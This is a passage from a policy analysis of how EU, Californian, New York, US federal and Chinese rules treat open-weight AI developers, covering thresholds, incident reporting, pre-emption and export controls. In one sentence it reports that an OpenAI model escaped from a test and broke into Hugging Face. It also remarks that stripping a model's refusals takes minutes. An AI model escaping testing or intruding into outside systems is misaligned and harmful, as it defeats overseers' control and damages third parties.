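Moonshot's Kimi K2, released a year later, is much better at programming but falls well below the threshold. It has about a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them for each token, and Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens. Its estimated training compute is therefore about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, less than a third of the threshold. The Commission can still designate a model below the threshold if its abilities justify it, and a developer above the threshold can argue that its model is not so risky. But the comparison shows that training compute is a poor predictor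 of what a model can do, especially as training methods improve.

A developer whose model poses systemic risk must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will, so the deadline may fall before training ends. The developer must also test the model, including with simulated attacks, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

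An open-weight developer can do the testing as well as anyone. It can also protect the weights until it publishes them, after which theft is no longer a concern. Tracking incidents is harder, because the developer will often learn about them from the news or not at all. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to meeting these duties, takes account of this. According to *Beyond the Binary*, the Code encourages open-weight developers to concentrate on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to the companies that will use the model. The French company Mistral, which publishes many of its models, agreed to follow the Code, but Meta refused.

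The Act has few rules for people who remove a model's safeguards. The Commission's guidelines treat someone who alters a model as its new developer only if the alteration takes more than about a third of the computation used to train the original. For Llama 3.1, that would be around 1.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. Removing a model's refusals can take only minutes and uses far less computation than that. If people who do this cause harm, the authorities have to rely on other laws, such as the ban on nudification tools.

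The Commission has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models already on the market before August 2025, including Llama 3.1, have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. For an open-weight model, such an order could affect only the copies on the developer's servers and on websites that cooperate.

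### California and New York

SB 1047 would have applied earlier in development than the European rules, and more strictly. It would have covered models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations and over $100 million to train. Before training, the developer would have needed a written safety plan, protection against theft and a way to shut the model down. Before release, the developer would have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

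The shutdown duty alarmed open-source developers because they could not switch off other people's copies. Legislators amended the bill to limit this duty to copies the developer controlled. But the duty of care still covered altered versions, unless someone had spent more than $10 million fine-tuning them. The attacker OpenAI imagined for gpt-oss, with a budget of over $1 million, could easily have stayed below that limit. A developer would therefore have had to take reasonable care against tampering that nobody knows how to prevent. Courts might have decided that good tests and filtered training data were enough, or that publishing a dangerous enough model was unreasonable in itself.

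In his veto message of September 2024, Newsom objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost. He thought this could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied regardless of whether a model was used in a high-risk setting or for important decisions. This second objection is close to Ng's, but the first implies that a law based on size might regulate too few developers. Newsom agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and asked a group of experts for advice. In a report the following June, they recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices.

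The result was SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025 and has been in force since January 2026. It keeps the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> calculations but mainly requires developers to disclose safety information. A developer above the threshold must publish basic information about each new model when releasing it. If its annual revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeds $500 million, it must also publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks and summaries of its risk assessments. The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage.

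Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law protects employees who raise concerns, and large developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

An open-weight developer can comply with SB 53, because the law does not make it guarantee anything about other people's copies. The requirement to explain how it protects its weights applies only to unreleased weights. SB 53 also covers risks from models that large developers use internally, which the EU's research exclusion may leave out. So if a model escaped from a test, as OpenAI's did before it broke into Hugging Face, California might learn something about the risks even though the model was not on sale.

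SB 53 doesn't let California block a dangerous model if the developer has published its plan and followed it. Llama 3.1, trained with 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, falls below the law's computing threshold. The revenue test exempts small companies from most of the paperwork, but a laboratory with little revenue could also train a very dangerous model and avoid the stricter duties.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed would have banned releasing any covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the law close to SB 53, so an open-weight developer should be able to comply with both. New York gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and is creating an office within its financial regulator to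 oversee them. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

### Will federal law override the states?

Pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law, could remove these rules before they have had much effect. President Trump has tried to pre-empt state AI laws without waiting for Congress. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override some state laws. But Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) points out that none of these measures is a statute. Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, argues that neither the president nor the commission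 has the power to cancel state laws.

These measures have also affected rules about how AI is used. In 2024, Colorado passed a law to prevent AI from discriminating in decisions about things such as jobs and housing, the sort of application Ng wants governments to regulate. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop the law, and the Justice Department joined the case, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). In May, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced the law with a weaker one that mainly requires giving people notice.

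Congress could override state AI laws, but its members disagree about what should replace them. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a bipartisan draft from June that would have made large developers address and disclose catastrophic risks. In return, it would have banned state laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years.

The Senate considered a stronger bill. Negotiators wanted developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and they wanted the government to be able to block the release of certain unsafe models, subject to a challenge in court (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The bill would have overridden state laws. Negotiators disagreed over who would run the safety tests, among other things, and the talks had stalled by the end of September (Everett and Gold, 2026,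 *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

The leading House bill is now the FRONTIER Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. It would stop states from placing new duties on developers to disclose risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. SB 53 and the RAISE Act largely cover disclosure and incident reporting, so the bill would affect them directly. In November Trahan called for a version that would make the federal rules a minimum. If the federal deadline for reporting an incident were five days, for example, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline, but California's 15-day deadline would be too long.

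Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, which makes Trahan's approach more likely to pass there. But any bill would still have to survive a presidential veto, as Londono (2026) explains in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*. The state laws remain in effect for now.

### The executive order of June 2026

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the White House order Trump signed on 2 June, rejects the idea of an "FDA for AI", which some officials had used to describe the planned system before he signed, according to Tech Policy Press. Nothing in the order's section on new models authorises a compulsory licence for their "development, publication, release, or distribution".

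Instead, the order sets up a voluntary system for models that are especially good at hacking. The government tests models against a classified benchmark, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which ones count as "covered frontier models". The developer of such a model can give the government access for up to 30 days before anyone else outside the company gets it. The developer and the government then choose trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, to receive the model early.

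An open-weight developer would gain more from taking part than a closed one, because it cannot correct a mistake after publishing the weights. But it can decline, and a Chinese laboratory is unlikely to send its models to the National Security Agency. The order also doesn't cover biological weapons.

It is also unclear how voluntary the system is. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreigner could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The two measures don't formally conflict, because the order says only that its own section creates no licensing power, and the department relied on export law. But a developer that knows it could suddenly lose all its foreign customers has a good reason to volunteer. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, wrote in October that the government had still not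 published the details. Outsiders did not know which models the system covered, or whether companies in it could share their models with foreign governments. Britain has a particular interest in the second question because its AI Security Institute did not get to test Mythos 5.1 before release.

### Why export controls work better on hosted models

Brian Egan, a former State Department legal adviser, called the controls on Anthropic "unprecedented" in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Export law usually covers things that leave the country or information that a foreigner receives. A foreigner who uses Fable 5 receives only its answers, while the weights stay on the server. In earlier guidance on cloud computing, the Commerce Department said that letting foreign customers run software on American servers did not normally count as exporting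 it. Anthropic complied with the controls and did not challenge them in court.

Whatever its legal basis, the directive was easy to carry out because one company controlled all access. Published weights are harder to restrict, both legally and practically. American export rules generally don't cover software that anyone can freely obtain. In January 2025 the Biden administration introduced controls on the weights of the most powerful closed models but exempted published weights, and the Trump administration abandoned the rule that May. Even if the government removed the exemption for published weights, it could not stop people without a licence from using files they already have.

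The US government could try to require a licence before a developer publishes a model's weights for the first time. But to comply with a ban on foreign users, the developer would have to check the identity of everyone who downloads the model and stop them from passing it on. Just Security argues that such checks would destroy open access and do little about misuse within the United States.

Requiring a licence to publish model weights might also violate the constitutional right to free speech. In the 1990s, the US government treated encryption software as a weapon and required a licence to publish it online. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued, and in 1999 a federal appeals court held that his source code was speech. The court later withdrew that decision to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. It is less clear that weights count as speech, because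 programmers read source code to learn from one another, while nobody reads a model's billions of numbers for ideas. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question open but still advises including protections for speech in any licensing system.

Governments have more power over companies than over model files. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls can still work if they are applied at the right points. These could include advanced chips, which have to be manufactured and shipped, and hosting companies. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that governments should drop export controls that fail to achieve their aims. It also says that firms providing access to models are often in the best position to act against misuse, although attackers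 with their own hardware can avoid these firms.

In the summer of 2026, some American officials suggested restricting Chinese open models in response to the alleged distillation of American ones. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table", according to Lawfare. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models. Sanctions would affect companies such as Airbnb far more than criminals.

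### China's draft export controls

China regulates AI at home mainly when a company offers it to the public. Its 2023 rules on generative AI exclude research and development that stays within an organisation. The rules apply to both open and closed models, but *Beyond the Binary* notes that they focus more on matters such as content and intellectual property than on the dangers of advanced models.

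On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or APIs. This is almost the reverse of the American directive, which cut off foreigners' use of models whose weights had never left Anthropic's control. Under the Chinese draft, a company could keep serving foreign customers from servers in China, but might need permission to install the same model on a server in Singapore.

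The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, so it would not affect the Kimi and Qwen weights already available for download. Open-source exports of listed technology would get simplified licensing. The ministry says that most AI technology will remain freely exportable and that its aims include preventing misuse. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, after the draft appeared, so the proposal has not ended the release of powerful open models.

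A Chinese open-weight developer can probably comply by applying for a licence before it publishes. The rule's effect will depend on how often the ministry refuses. If the ministry approved nearly everything, the rule would be little more than a register of releases. If it refused the most capable models, it could keep the leading open weights from reaching foreigners, which no American or European law can do. Criminals would then lose access to future versions, as would Airbnb and DoorDash, which rely on these models.
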